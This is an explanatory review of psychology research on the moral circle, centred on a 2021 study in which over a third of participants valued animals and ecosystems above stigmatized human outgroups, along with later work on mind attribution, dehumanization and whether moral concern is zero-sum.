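# "Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers": A 2021 Study of Who Values Nature Over Human Outgroups

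## The moral circle and how psychologists measure it

Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos's *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (2021) is a psychology paper about how people divide their moral concern between nature and other people. It reports three studies with 985 participants, over a third of whom attributed more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to marginalized or stigmatized people. These participants do not easily fit a familiar picture of moral concern, in which concern is strongest for family, weaker for strangers and then outgroups (groups a person does not belong to), and weakest for animals and plants.

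All three authors study where people draw moral boundaries. Rottman runs the Developing Moral Values Lab at Franklin and Marshall College and, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, also studies disgust and children's trust in what others tell them. Crimston led the team that built the Moral Expansiveness Scale, the questionnaire explained below. Syropoulos, Law and other colleagues later used multinational surveys to study the question of nature versus humans in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*.

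### The expanding circle

The moral circle is the boundary around the beings and things a person thinks deserve moral concern. The image goes back at least to the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote in 1869 that people are born with selfish feelings far stronger than their benevolent ones, and that the function of morality is to reverse this. In his account, benevolence begins with the family, and "soon the circle expanding includes first a class, then a nation", then a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally animals. Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017) quote this passage in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* and interpret it as a theory of stages, driven by affection rather than reasoning.

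The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), but he explained the circle's growth differently. He argued that altruism evolved because it helped kin and tribe, and that it was long limited to them. People then extended it through reasoning. In his view, someone who thinks impartially comes to see that their own interests matter no more than anyone else's, and he saw no reason to exclude strangers or other species.

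Lecky and Singer were both describing change over time, but psychologists use the rings to describe how one person's concern is arranged at a given moment. Graham and colleagues list the usual sequence from the center outward: self, immediate family, extended family, friends, local community, nation, world region, all humans, all mammals, all animals, all living things, and everything, including rocks.

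This concentric picture bundles together two claims that are easy to run into one:

- *One order.* There is a single order of priority, from family at the center to nature at the edge.
- *Only size differs.* People differ in how far out along that order their concern reaches, and in nothing else.

Together they predict that anyone who cares a good deal about a forest will care at least as much about a refugee, because the refugee stands closer to the center. But evidence for a single order often comes from averages, and an average order can hold even when a large minority of people reverse part of it. So the claim about size needs to be tested separately, person by person.

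### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Early questionnaires treated the moral circle as a single boundary. Participants circled the entities they would include or crossed out the ones they would exclude. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness*, a review of the field by Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), notes that people who decided whom to exclude ended up with larger circles than people who decided whom to include. Yes-or-no answers also miss differences in degree, since someone may grant moral standing to both a daughter and a chicken but in very different amounts.

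Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, replaced the line with graded rings. By moral expansiveness they meant how much moral concern a person extends in total, counting both breadth (how many kinds of entity) and depth (how strongly). Their Moral Expansiveness Scale, or MES, asks a participant to place each of 30 targets in one of four zones:

- *Inner circle, 3 points.* The target deserves the highest concern, and the participant feels personally responsible for its treatment.
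- *Outer circle, 2 points.* The target deserves moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
- *Fringes of moral concern, 1 point.* The target deserves minimal concern and the participant owes it nothing.
- *Outside the moral boundary, 0 points.* The target deserves no concern, and feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical".

The targets fall into ten categories of three, so a category can score from 0 to 9 and the whole scale from 0 to 90. The researchers first tried an eleventh category, objects such as rocks, but dropped it because most participants struggled to think about an object's moral standing.

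The table below shows the American version, with the average scores of the 117 people in the first validation study and the answers of one invented respondent, Dana.

| Category | Targets | Average (0–9) | Dana's placements | Dana's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, neighbor, co-worker | 6.40 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
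| Revered people | US president, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| Stigmatized people | gay person, person with an intellectual disability, refugee | 5.35 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Outgroup | foreign citizen, member of the opposing party, person of another religion | 4.52 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
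| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Dana's total is the sum of the last column, 41 out of 90, a little under the sample's average of 44.

A second invented respondent, Lee, answers like Dana except in four categories. Lee gives stigmatized people 3 points instead of 5, the outgroup 2 instead of 4, the environment 5 instead of 3 and plants 4 instead of 2. Lee's total is also 41, even though Dana ranks outgroups above the environment and Lee does the opposite. Rottman and colleagues criticize earlier research on this point, arguing that people trade off one kind of entity against another, so a sum can hide how they divide their concern.

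Groups of people can differ in whom they care about most, as well as in how large their moral circles are. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared ordinary people with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their giving. The effective altruists showed less concern than the comparison group for friends and family, but more for every other human category, including villains, and for animals.

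### How firm is the average order?

The averages in the table run roughly from family to nature, with villains at the bottom because of what they have done, but some neighboring categories differ only slightly. Outgroups score about two thirds of a point out of nine higher than high-sentience animals, while individual scores in both categories typically lie about two points from the average. Many people could therefore rate high-sentience animals above outgroups, even though the averages are in the opposite order.

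Correlations in the same study also suggest that moral circles differ in more than size, though with only 117 people the evidence is tentative. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.) If circles differed only in size, people with high scores for the environment should have high scores for outgroups too. But the correlation between those two scores was .15, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. The correlation between scores for the environment and plants was .78.

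Even the average order varies slightly between samples. In Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues' *Moral expansiveness short form* (2018), which introduced a ten-target version of the scale, participants who took the full version put the environment slightly ahead of high-sentience animals. A small part of the order also results from an exclusion rule. Crimston and colleagues excluded anyone who scored villains above family or ingroup members, because they assumed these people were not taking the task seriously. That assumption is reasonable for most of them, and the rule does not concern how people ranked nature against outgroups. In the same paper, Crimston and colleagues acknowledged that some individuals might give the environment more concern than outgroup members, but they did not count how many.

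### What the total predicts

The 2016 paper instead used the total mostly to predict who would make sacrifices for others. In one study of 119 people, those with higher totals more often favored distant causes over national ones, such as cheap medicine overseas over the best hospitals at home (correlation .42), or great ape habitats over a stable cost of living. They were also somewhat more willing to imagine giving a kidney to someone outside the family (.25) and money to animal and environmental charities (.35).

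In another study, 289 people imagined that a dictator was about to wipe out a group but would spare it if one volunteer died in its place. The groups included people from the participant's hometown, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. Participants stated how many members would have to be at risk before they would give their own life. Higher totals correlated with greater willingness to do so (.25). The correlation remained after Crimston and colleagues adjusted for 17 other variables, including empathy and identification with all humanity, but the total explained only about 2 percent more of the variation in willingness than those variables did alone.

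Only one test measured behavior rather than answers to hypothetical questions. In it, 89 Australian psychology students could stay behind, for no extra credit, to write in support of legal personhood for a captive chimpanzee called Tommy. Each additional point on the MES raised the odds of writing by about 6 percent, so a ten-point difference raised them by roughly 80 percent. The confidence interval barely excluded zero effect, so the size of this estimate is unreliable.

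So the total score measures something real, if modest, but it is less stable than a personality trait might be. When Crimston and colleagues gave the short form to 307 people twice, five weeks apart, the two scores correlated at .61. Someone who scores just above a cutoff may well score below it a few weeks later, which matters for any study that sorts people into types.

### Experience, agency and moral worth

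When people place a dolphin nearer the center of the moral circle than a fish, psychologists usually explain it by mind attribution, the judgment that a being has mental capacities such as feeling, thinking or planning.

The standard way of dividing those capacities comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). Visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, among them a baby, an adult man, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. Each survey covered one question, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain, and the team collected 2,399 completed surveys. The team then used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together, to sort 18 capacities into two groups. *Experience* covers feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. *Agency* covers planning and acting, including self-control, memory and telling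 right from wrong. Participants rated God high in agency and low in experience. In the paper's supporting material, consciousness belongs almost equally to both groups.

Perceived experience and perceived agency correlated with different moral judgments. The more experience participants perceived in a character, the more painful they would find it to harm that character (correlation .85, against .26 for agency). The more agency they perceived, the more they thought the character deserved punishment for causing a death (.82, against .22 for experience). Roughly, people assign responsibility based on agency and rights based on experience. Theriault and Young (2014) explain that treating something as having goals helps people predict what it will do, but that only attributing emotional experience to it accounts for their concern about what happens to it.

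Those correlations compare 13 characters with one another, so they don't show whether a person who sees more feeling in cows also cares more about cows. One of the 2016 MES studies addressed this more directly by asking 91 people to rate all 30 targets on their capacity for fear and pain. People who attributed more experience to the targets overall had higher MES totals, but the correlation was modest (.30) and again concerned sums across all the targets.

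It is also unclear whether people see a mind and then care, or sometimes decide how much to care and then see a mind to match. The 2018 review by Crimston and colleagues describes research in which people about to eat meat became less likely to include animals in their moral circle, apparently to ease the discomfort of harming a conscious being. The division of mind into experience and agency is open to dispute too. Bownds (2017) reproduces the abstract of a paper whose four studies found three components instead, relating to the body, the heart and the mind, each mixing some experience with some agency.

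### Anthropomorphism and dehumanization

People can attribute more mind than usual to things that are not human, or less than usual to people. The first is called anthropomorphism, which means attributing humanlike mental capacities to something that is not human. It is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who rates a cow's capacity for fear higher than average may be right.

Dehumanization is the denial of human qualities to people. Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes two forms. The animal-like form denies people what separates humans from other species, such as refinement and self-control, while the machine-like form denies them warmth and emotion. Researchers now use the word for much milder cases as well as for the atrocities it brings to mind. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) treats dehumanization as a matter of degree, best judged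 by comparing one target with another, and as distinct from dislike. Rottman and colleagues use the word in this comparative sense, to mean attributing relatively little mind to members of outgroups.

Researchers still disagree about whether they can separate dehumanization from dislike. *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (Enock, Flavell and Tipper, 2021) argues for distinguishing dehumanization from preference for one's own group.

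Anthropomorphism and dehumanization need not occur in the same person. Someone could attribute a lot of mind to both cows and refugees, or little to either. Rottman and colleagues predicted that people who value nature above human outgroups would see relatively more mind in animals and relatively less in those outgroups.

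## The 2021 studies: who ranked nature above outgroups, and how they saw minds

Rottman and colleagues suspected that some people, the "tree-huggers", attribute more moral worth to animals and ecosystems than to members of marginalized or stigmatized groups, while others, the "human-lovers", do the opposite. Each label depends on how a person's own ratings compare, so someone who gives nature a modest score and outgroups a slightly lower one is a tree-hugger, even if a human-lover gives nature a much higher score.

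The team also predicted that tree-huggers and human-lovers would have the same total moral concern, since people often treat concern as zero-sum, with more for one target leaving less for others. They expected the two groups to differ in how much mind they attribute to animals and to people, because people tend to care more about beings in which they see more mind.

The three studies supported each prediction. Over a third of the 985 participants valued nature over outgroups. Tree-huggers and human-lovers had the same total moral concern. Compared with human-lovers, tree-huggers attributed relatively more mental capacities to animals and relatively fewer to outgroup members. The one-third share may not hold for any whole country. Law and colleagues, whose team includes all three of the 2021 authors, later described the earlier evidence as coming from "limited U.S. samples".

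### How totals and averages hide the reversal

Dana and Lee, the invented respondents from earlier, had equal totals but opposite priorities. An average can also hide such a difference, as three more invented respondents show. Each rates nature and outgroups on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Respondent | Nature | Outgroups | Total | Nature minus outgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 8 | 4 | 12 | +4 |
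| Tom | 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| Ines | 5 | 7 | 12 | −2 |
| Average | 5.7 | 6.3 | 12 | −0.7 |

These three people have the same total, and the averages across them fit the concentric picture, with outgroups slightly ahead of nature. Only the last column, calculated separately for each person, shows that one of them ranks nature above outgroups.

This is true of totals in general. If N is a person's nature score and O is their outgroup score, then N + O is the total and N − O is the tilt toward nature. Across a sample, the covariance of the total and the tilt equals the variance of N minus the variance of O. If people vary about as much on nature as on outgroups, that covariance is close to zero, and the total is almost no help in predicting the tilt.

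Real scores come close to this. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, asked 693 online participants to place ten natural targets and ten outgroup targets in the rings of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, from 0 to 3. The standard deviations were .73 for nature and .68 for outgroups. With spreads that similar, the sum of the two scores and the tilt would correlate at only about .07 or .08, for any plausible correlation between the scores themselves. (Tree-huggers and human-lovers will therefore tend to have similar totals anyway, which matters for whether equal totals show that concern is limited.)

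The averages in that sample were 1.56 for nature and 1.57 for outgroups. Unless almost everyone rated the two alike, people who favored nature must have nearly offset those who favored outgroups.

People who love nature can also care about people. Drosinou, Palomäki and colleagues (2025), in *HEXACO personality dimensions as predictors of environmental attitudes*, summarize the 2021 paper as showing that valuing people and valuing nature go together. In their summary, people typically extend concern to outgroups first and nature second, while some put nature first. These findings are compatible because generous people can value both outgroups and nature highly and still differ over which comes first.

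### What remains of the single order

If over a third of participants reverse part of the order, no single order describes everyone, and someone who cares a lot about a forest may care less about a refugee.

At least part of the split between people who ranked nature above outgroups and those who did the reverse is probably real. In the 2021 studies, people's answers about moral worth lined up with their answers to separate questions about minds, which shouldn't happen if the split came only from careless answering. Carelessness could still account for some of it. If everyone valued outgroups very slightly more than nature but answered a bit carelessly, many would rank nature higher by chance. It is therefore harder to judge how many of the third who ranked nature higher had a firm preference and how many were close to a tie.

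The number of people who count as tree-huggers also depends on which outgroup members the measure includes. Rottman and colleagues were concerned with marginalized and stigmatized groups. In one of their 2024 studies, Syropoulos and colleagues used a ten-target short form with a murderer among its three outgroup members, although they analyzed only the total score. Someone who values a dolphin over a murderer is judging what the murderer did. If a measure used such targets, more people would count as tree-huggers, but the results wouldn't show much about attitudes toward refugees or homeless people.

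The order of the outer rings can also change between groups of people. Syropoulos and colleagues were mainly interested in "longtermists", people who agreed strongly with statements about influencing and protecting the far future. In their largest study, of 1,166 people, the 302 longtermists gave nature an average of 1.86 and outgroups 1.78, while everyone else gave nature 1.51 and outgroups 1.54. In a study of 521 people that used the same scale, both groups rated outgroups slightly higher than nature. These gaps are small, and I would not read much into any one of them, but the order changes easily enough that the ranking is not very stable.

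The 2021 paper compares nature with outgroups, so it doesn't show where family and friends rank. A person can rank an old forest above refugees and still rank their sister above both. In the 2024 sample of 693, family and ingroup targets averaged 2.86 out of 3, far above both nature and outgroups.

### How much less mind is "relatively less"?

Rottman and colleagues describe tree-huggers as having elevated rates of both anthropomorphism and dehumanization. "Dehumanization" sounds harsher than the comparison behind it. To use invented numbers, the finding would hold if tree-huggers rated the minds of outgroup members at 6.2 on a seven-point scale and those of animals at 5.2, while human-lovers gave 6.6 and 4.6. Both groups would still see a great deal of mind in outgroup members, and more than in animals.

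Ratings from a later study suggest that the real difference could be about this mild. Syropoulos and colleagues adapted the 2021 paper's questionnaire, the Measure of Mind Attribution, for their study of 521 people. Participants rated their agreement with 13 statements about outgroup members, for example that a homeless person can conceptualize abstract ideas, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Longtermists averaged 6.46 and everyone else 6.27. The 0.19-point gap was statistically significant and equal to a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. So one group can reliably attribute less mind to outgroups than another does and still agree with nearly every statement. The study did not compare tree-huggers with human-lovers, whose gap may have been larger.

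The same 521 people also rated Muslims, Mexican immigrants and members of ISIS on a much blunter measure, the Ascent of Man scale. Participants see a row of silhouettes running from an apelike ancestor to a modern human and mark how evolved they think a group is. Longtermists gave an average rating of 86 out of 100, and the rest gave 80. Including ISIS surely lowered both averages. Still, marking a group as less evolved is an open claim about its humanity, unlike choosing "agree" rather than "strongly agree" when asked whether a homeless person can think abstractly.

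The animal findings have a similar problem. Comparing two groups provides no neutral point, so it cannot show which group is closer to the truth about animals. One could just as well say the human-lovers attribute too little mind to cows.

### Cause, consequence or shared source

The paper's title says that anthropomorphism and dehumanization "predict" valuing nature over outgroups. In statistics, this means only that knowing how much people anthropomorphize nature or dehumanize outgroups helps in guessing whether they value nature more. Seeing a mind in something might lead people to care about it, caring about it might lead them to see a mind in it, or something else might raise or lower both.

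The idea that mind comes first is the most intuitive, and some research on people supports it. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Cuddy and others on survivors of Hurricane Katrina. The less participants thought that survivors from another racial group felt emotions such as grief and mourning, the less willing they were to help, though this is again a correlation. In an experiment by Vaes and others, participants treated a stranger who expressed disappointment better than one who expressed anger. The researchers chose disappointment because people think only humans feel it, but a disappointed stranger is also more pleasant to deal with than an angry one.

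In the study of 521 people, Syropoulos and colleagues found a very weak correlation (.09) between how much mind participants attributed to people living in the future and how much moral concern they had for them. Moral concern correlated far more strongly (.43) with a felt obligation to protect future people. The weak correlation may be partly because most participants rated future people near the top of the scale for mind, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The same limit could affect ratings of outgroups.

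Experiments also suggest that moral judgment can come before the perception of a mind. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports four experiments by Ward and others, in which participants attributed more mind to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse after seeing someone harm it on purpose. Since the targets were not conscious, it seems that seeing a victim led participants to see a mind, rather than the other way around. A tree-hugger who already regards livestock as victims could come to attribute more feeling to them in the same way. The research on meat-eaters described earlier also suggests this, since people about to eat an animal had a reason to care less about it.

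A similar idea about outgroups is that people play down the minds of those their own group has harmed, because this eases their guilt. Two influential papers reported this effect, but Brennan and colleagues point out that both relied partly on small student samples and on interactions that did not always reach significance. They tested the idea again in three preregistered studies. In one, 252 British adults read about residents of Lagos. Some read that climate change was harming the residents and that people in the UK shared the blame, some read the same account but with oil companies to blame, and some read about life in Lagos with no mention of harm. They all then rated how much people in Lagos typically feel each of 16 emotions, half of which people usually regard as unique to humans.

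Blame did not affect how strongly participants attributed the uniquely human emotions. The other two studies, one of them about exploited workers in the fashion industry, gave the same result. In all three, participants who had read about harm attributed more *negative* emotion to the people harmed, whether or not animals share that emotion. This is close to what Ward's team found, but participants may simply have guessed, sensibly, that people who suffer feel bad. So the evidence that valuation shapes mind attribution is stronger for animals than for outgroups, at least where the motive is guilt.

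Ratings of worth and mind could also share a cause. *The History of AI Rights Research* describes work by Piazza and others, who ran four studies with animals to test whether harmfulness matters at least as much to moral standing as mind does. If tree-huggers see animals as harmless and some stigmatized people as threatening, that alone might lead them to rate animals higher, and those people lower, on both worth and mind. Simply liking animals and disliking those people could have the same effect.

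### Mind denial or dislike?

In a series of papers with Florence Enock and others, Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, has raised the main objection to research on subtle dehumanization. People tend to rate a disliked group low on anything that sounds good, so if the "human" qualities on a questionnaire are mostly admirable, such as civility or warmth, ordinary dislike will look like a denial of humanity.

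Enock and colleagues tested this with character traits. They first had 30 people rate how far each of 60 traits belongs to humans rather than to other species. "Cynical" and "corrupt" were rated the most human, just ahead of "cultured". The team then picked ten desirable and ten undesirable traits that were, on average, equally human. Shortly before the 2019 general election, they asked 130 UK residents how typical each trait was of supporters and opponents of Brexit. Participants rated their own side higher on the desirable traits and the other side higher on the undesirable ones. Across all 20 traits, their ratings of the two sides did not differ significantly. If participants had seen their opponents as less human, they should also have rated them as less corrupt and spiteful. The pattern also held for immigrants and criminals.

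Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, made the same case about emotions. Guilt and remorse are unpleasant, but feeling them suggests good character, so denying that a group feels them can be a way of calling its members unkind. To find out how common this problem is, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, had 600 people rate 250 emotion terms, then checked the terms used in 152 earlier studies. In 79.6 percent of those studies, the uniquely human emotions were also the kinder ones.

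That figure does not show that the studies reached the wrong conclusion, and Bunce and colleagues say they were not trying to settle whether the theory is correct. They also quote the psychologist Jeroen Vaes, who argues that many more studies than Enock's team admits have found dehumanization beyond prejudice.

The objection does not directly apply to the 2021 result. Enock and colleagues list three accounts of subtle dehumanization, in which people deny outgroups mental states in general, uniquely human emotions, or human character traits. Their experiments tested the accounts based on emotions and traits. The 2021 measure is closer to the account based on mental states, because it is about capacities. Judging by the 2024 version, some of its content is also fairly neutral. One statement in that version is that future people have many feelings, which can be true even of thoroughly unpleasant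 people.

But other content is not neutral. Being able to conceptualize abstract ideas sounds a lot like being clever, and people readily call groups they dislike stupid. Tree-huggers differed from human-lovers in opposite directions for animals and for people, so the difference isn't simply that one group gives higher ratings to everything. But favoritism could also explain this pattern, since people might be fond of animals and wary of certain outgroups.

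I suspect dislike accounts for some of the result but not all of it. A better questionnaire could test this by including mental capacities that are equally sophisticated but much less flattering, such as plotting revenge or nursing a grudge. Tree-huggers should rate outgroup members lower on these capacities than human-lovers do if they see less mind in them, but higher if they mainly dislike them.

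## Later tests: is the order fixed, and is moral concern limited?

Law and colleagues looked for the same split outside the United States. They reanalyzed answers from 7,443 students in 42 countries and from 640,178 people in nationally representative samples of the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, two long-running studies of public attitudes. Across these datasets, at least 25 percent of people valued nature over humans and about 35 percent valued humans over nature.

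That leaves up to 40 percent who favored neither. Among people who took a side, roughly two in five (25 out of 60) chose nature. People still put humans first on average, but the reversal is clearly not limited to a few American samples.

The drop from over a third in 2021 to about a quarter may have more to do with the questionnaires than with the people. Law and colleagues had to use existing data, and general surveys rarely have room for more than a few questions on one subject. People who answer one short question about nature and one about humans will often give the same response to both, so a slight preference in either direction can go unrecorded. Exact ties are rare when people place ten natural targets and ten human ones, as in the 2024 research by Syropoulos and colleagues. The choice of human targets also matters, since people in general are easier to value than the stigmatized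 groups in the 2021 paper.

A person's country only weakly predicted their ranking. National characteristics explained just 5 to 7 percent of the variation in how much moral worth people attributed. Still, people in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance tended to favor nature more.

Security might explain part of this. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, quote Christian Welzel, a lead researcher for the World Values Survey, who argues that people become more tolerant and look beyond their own group once they stop fearing for their survival. But that would predict larger moral circles in safe countries, with more concern for both outgroups and forests, so it doesn't explain a tilt toward nature.

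### Children and the usual order

*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews research, mostly with children between 5 and 10, in which moral circles narrow with age. If reasoning gradually pushes concern outward from the family, as Singer argued, young children should instead have the narrowest circles.

In one study, children heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood nearby. Younger children in all five countries thought that all of these bystanders had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only the parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still expected friends and strangers to help, and in Uganda older children expected it even more than younger ones. In another study, younger American children were more likely than older children and adults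 to think a bystander had to help someone in need, whether that person was near or far away.

The results for animals bear most directly on the question of nature versus outgroups. When asked whom to save, American children aged 5 to 9 tended to choose two dogs or ten pigs over one person. Adults chose one person over even 100 dogs or 100 pigs. On an adapted version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, children aged about 4 put more animals at the center than older children did, while those aged about 10 put more people there.

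In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola and Wilks (2025) used dilemmas about humans and monkeys of differing cognitive capacity. Children in the United States and Spain were less likely than adults to put humans first, whatever the capacities of the individuals involved. This is indirect evidence that the age difference isn't simply due to children crediting animals with more intelligence than adults do, though beliefs about what animals feel may still play a role.

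So the order that adults show on average seems to be at least partly learned, though Marshall and colleagues note that even the youngest children often somewhat favor those close to them. Their review covers children's judgments about what people *ought* to do. Findings on what children actually do conflict, and in some studies older children give more to strangers, such as by donating more stickers.

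One explanation Marshall and colleagues offer is that young children may not yet grasp that helping one individual can leave less for another. If so, some of the narrowing would come from learning that time and money are limited, which would not show whether concern itself is limited.

### Why equal totals do not show a limit

In October 2022 Rottman gave a seminar in Oxford contrasting moral expansiveness with what he called moral capacity. In his abstract, published in St Cross College's *Dimensions of valuation* (2022), he gives the example of two people who are equally expansive but differ greatly in how much they value strangers over animals. He suggested that people may treat moral concern as "a finite, zero-sum resource".

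The 2021 finding that tree-huggers and human-lovers had equal totals fits this idea, but it would also fit a world in which concern had no limit at all. The two groups will tend to have similar totals anyway if nature scores (N) and outgroup scores (O) vary about equally, and writing out the covariance of tilt and total shows why this reveals nothing about a limit:

Cov(N − O, N + O) = Var(N) + Cov(N, O) − Cov(O, N) − Var(O) = Var(N) − Var(O)

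The two middle terms cancel. Only these terms depend on whether people who value nature more also value outgroups more or less, so equal totals are not evidence either way.

Four invented respondents make this concrete:

| Respondent | Nature (N) | Outgroups (O) | Total | Tilt (N − O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 1 | 4 | +2 |
| Sam | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Priya | 8 | 6 | 14 | +2 |
| Otto | 6 | 8 | 14 | −2 |

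The totals average 9 for both the tree-huggers (Ruth and Priya) and the human-lovers (Sam and Otto). But across all four people, the correlation between N and O is about +.72, so those who care more about nature also tend to care more about outgroups.

If everyone had the same fixed budget to split between nature and outgroups, N and O would add up to the same total for every *individual* and would correlate at −1. The negative correlation is weaker with more categories. When k categories share a fixed budget and vary equally, their correlations average −1/(k − 1), which is −.25 for five categories. A shared limit should therefore produce at least some negative correlations.

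Across their multinational surveys, Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that people value humans less when they value nature more.

This counts against a budget that is the same size for everyone, but people could still have fixed budgets of different sizes. Ruth and Sam might each have 4 points of concern to give, and Priya and Otto 14. Each of them would have to take from outgroups whatever they added to nature, and the correlation across the four would still be +.72. A survey that compares different people at one moment can't detect such a limit.

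### Fixed budgets and free ratings

Waytz and colleagues gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" to divide among 16 rings, from immediate family to all things in existence. The more conservative participants were, the larger the share they gave to humans (correlation .32). But the fixed total meant that each unit given to one ring left one fewer for the others, and the researchers acknowledged that this constraint was artificial.

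Waytz and colleagues therefore ran the task again with 263 people, who could hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, though the correlation fell to .14. Political views were unrelated to the total number of units people handed out. The researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives differ in how they distribute concern rather than in how much they have.

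That conclusion again rests on equal totals, which are especially hard to interpret here. Participants gave up nothing by entering larger numbers, and their totals ranged from 10 units to 10^53. A few enormous totals can therefore determine the correlation almost entirely. Waytz and colleagues got the same result after dropping the most extreme participant, but the next largest totals could dominate in the same way.

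In a side task of the 100-unit study, participants clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle, and heatmaps of these clicks became a political meme. According to *Viral heatmap gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), right-wing commentators used the meme to imply that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. But a click on an outer ring shows how far someone's concern reaches, and that person may still care most about their family.

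In *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim behind the meme. They first reanalyzed Moral Expansiveness Scale ratings from a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and from four online samples totaling 3,201. Participants can put every target in the inner circle on this scale, so rating one target highly doesn't require rating another lower. People who gave more concern to distant targets also tended to give more to close ones.

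The team then recruited 899 more people, with roughly equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and had them do both tasks. In the free ratings, people who cared more about distant targets did not care less about close ones. When the same people had to divide 100 points, those who gave more points to distant targets gave fewer to close ones. Liberals gave more points to plants and future generations than conservatives did, and slightly fewer to family and friends. Every political group put close relationships first in both tasks.

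The inner part of the usual order is therefore much more consistent than the outer part. One possible exception is that very conservative participants in the representative sample rated relatives and outgroups about equally, mainly because they gave relatives somewhat lower scores. This pattern did not recur in the new sample, and Law told Dolan he would treat it as a lead for future work.

Neither task can settle whether concern is limited, because dividing 100 points forces trade-offs and free ratings let people avoid them. But the comparison does show that the same people can look generous to everyone or forced to choose, depending on the task. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* summarizes two studies with a similar result, in which participants chose to empathize with animals more often when they did not have to pick between animals and humans.

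### Raising concern for one target

A better test would raise a person's concern for one target and see whether their concern for others falls. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, did this with future generations. Some participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path, then considered whether it would matter if a child cut herself on the shards next week rather than a century from now. Others imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a short speech. A control group did neither task.

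In the first experiment, 1,582 Americans then gave free ratings. Both exercises raised concern for people living 100 to 100,000 years from now, and concern for family, friends and nature did not change significantly. Concern for outgroups was higher in the committee group (1.93 out of 3) than in the control group (1.79).

That last result is weaker than it looks. Only 28 percent of the participants who finished were in the committee group, compared with 36 percent in each of the others, which suggests that more people quit when they had to write a speech. Those who stayed may have been more caring to begin with. The bottle exercise didn't have this dropout problem, and the experimenters reported no similar rise in concern for outgroups in it. There is stronger evidence that concern for future people rose without a visible drop in concern for anyone or anything else.

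The second experiment repeated the exercises with 1,588 other Americans, who then divided 100 points. These were the averages, leaving out the points for future generations and for non-living things:

| Group | Family, friends and acquaintances | Nature | Strangers and people in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 65.9 | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| Committee | 61.4 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| Broken bottle | 62.8 | 15.8 | 10.7 |

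Future generations gained points in both exercise groups, and these points came from family, friends and acquaintances. Nature and outgroups did not change significantly. A third experiment, with 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom, used only the bottle exercise. Again, the people closest to the participants lost points (1.9) and outgroups did not. Nature gained 0.8 points.

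So even under a strict budget, extra concern for one distant group did not reduce the share for another. Law, Young and Syropoulos suggest that people hesitate to take points from outgroups and nature because they see both as vulnerable. Another, simpler reason may be that people had far more points to take from close relationships, which held about two thirds of the total.

This evidence is encouraging for tree-huggers, but it is indirect. The exercises were about future people rather than forests or animals, and the outgroups were strangers and people in need, who attract less hostility than many stigmatized groups.

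In the control group's averages, the order of nature and outgroups also depends on whether points are counted in total or per item. Nature received more points in total, 14.6 against 10.7, but the task listed three kinds of nature (mammals, other animals, and plants and trees) and two kinds of outgroup. Outgroups received slightly more per item, 5.4 points against 4.9.

### Prejudice and disregard for animals

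In a separate line of research, *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) used a 2008 survey of 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Participants picked, from a list of 15 groups, those they would not want as neighbors, and said how far they agreed that "humans were meant to rule over nature". More prejudiced people agreed more, even after Jaeger adjusted for education, religiosity, politics and other background factors. This suggests that concern for animals does not come at the expense of concern for people. If it did, people who look down on other human groups should, on the whole, value animals more.

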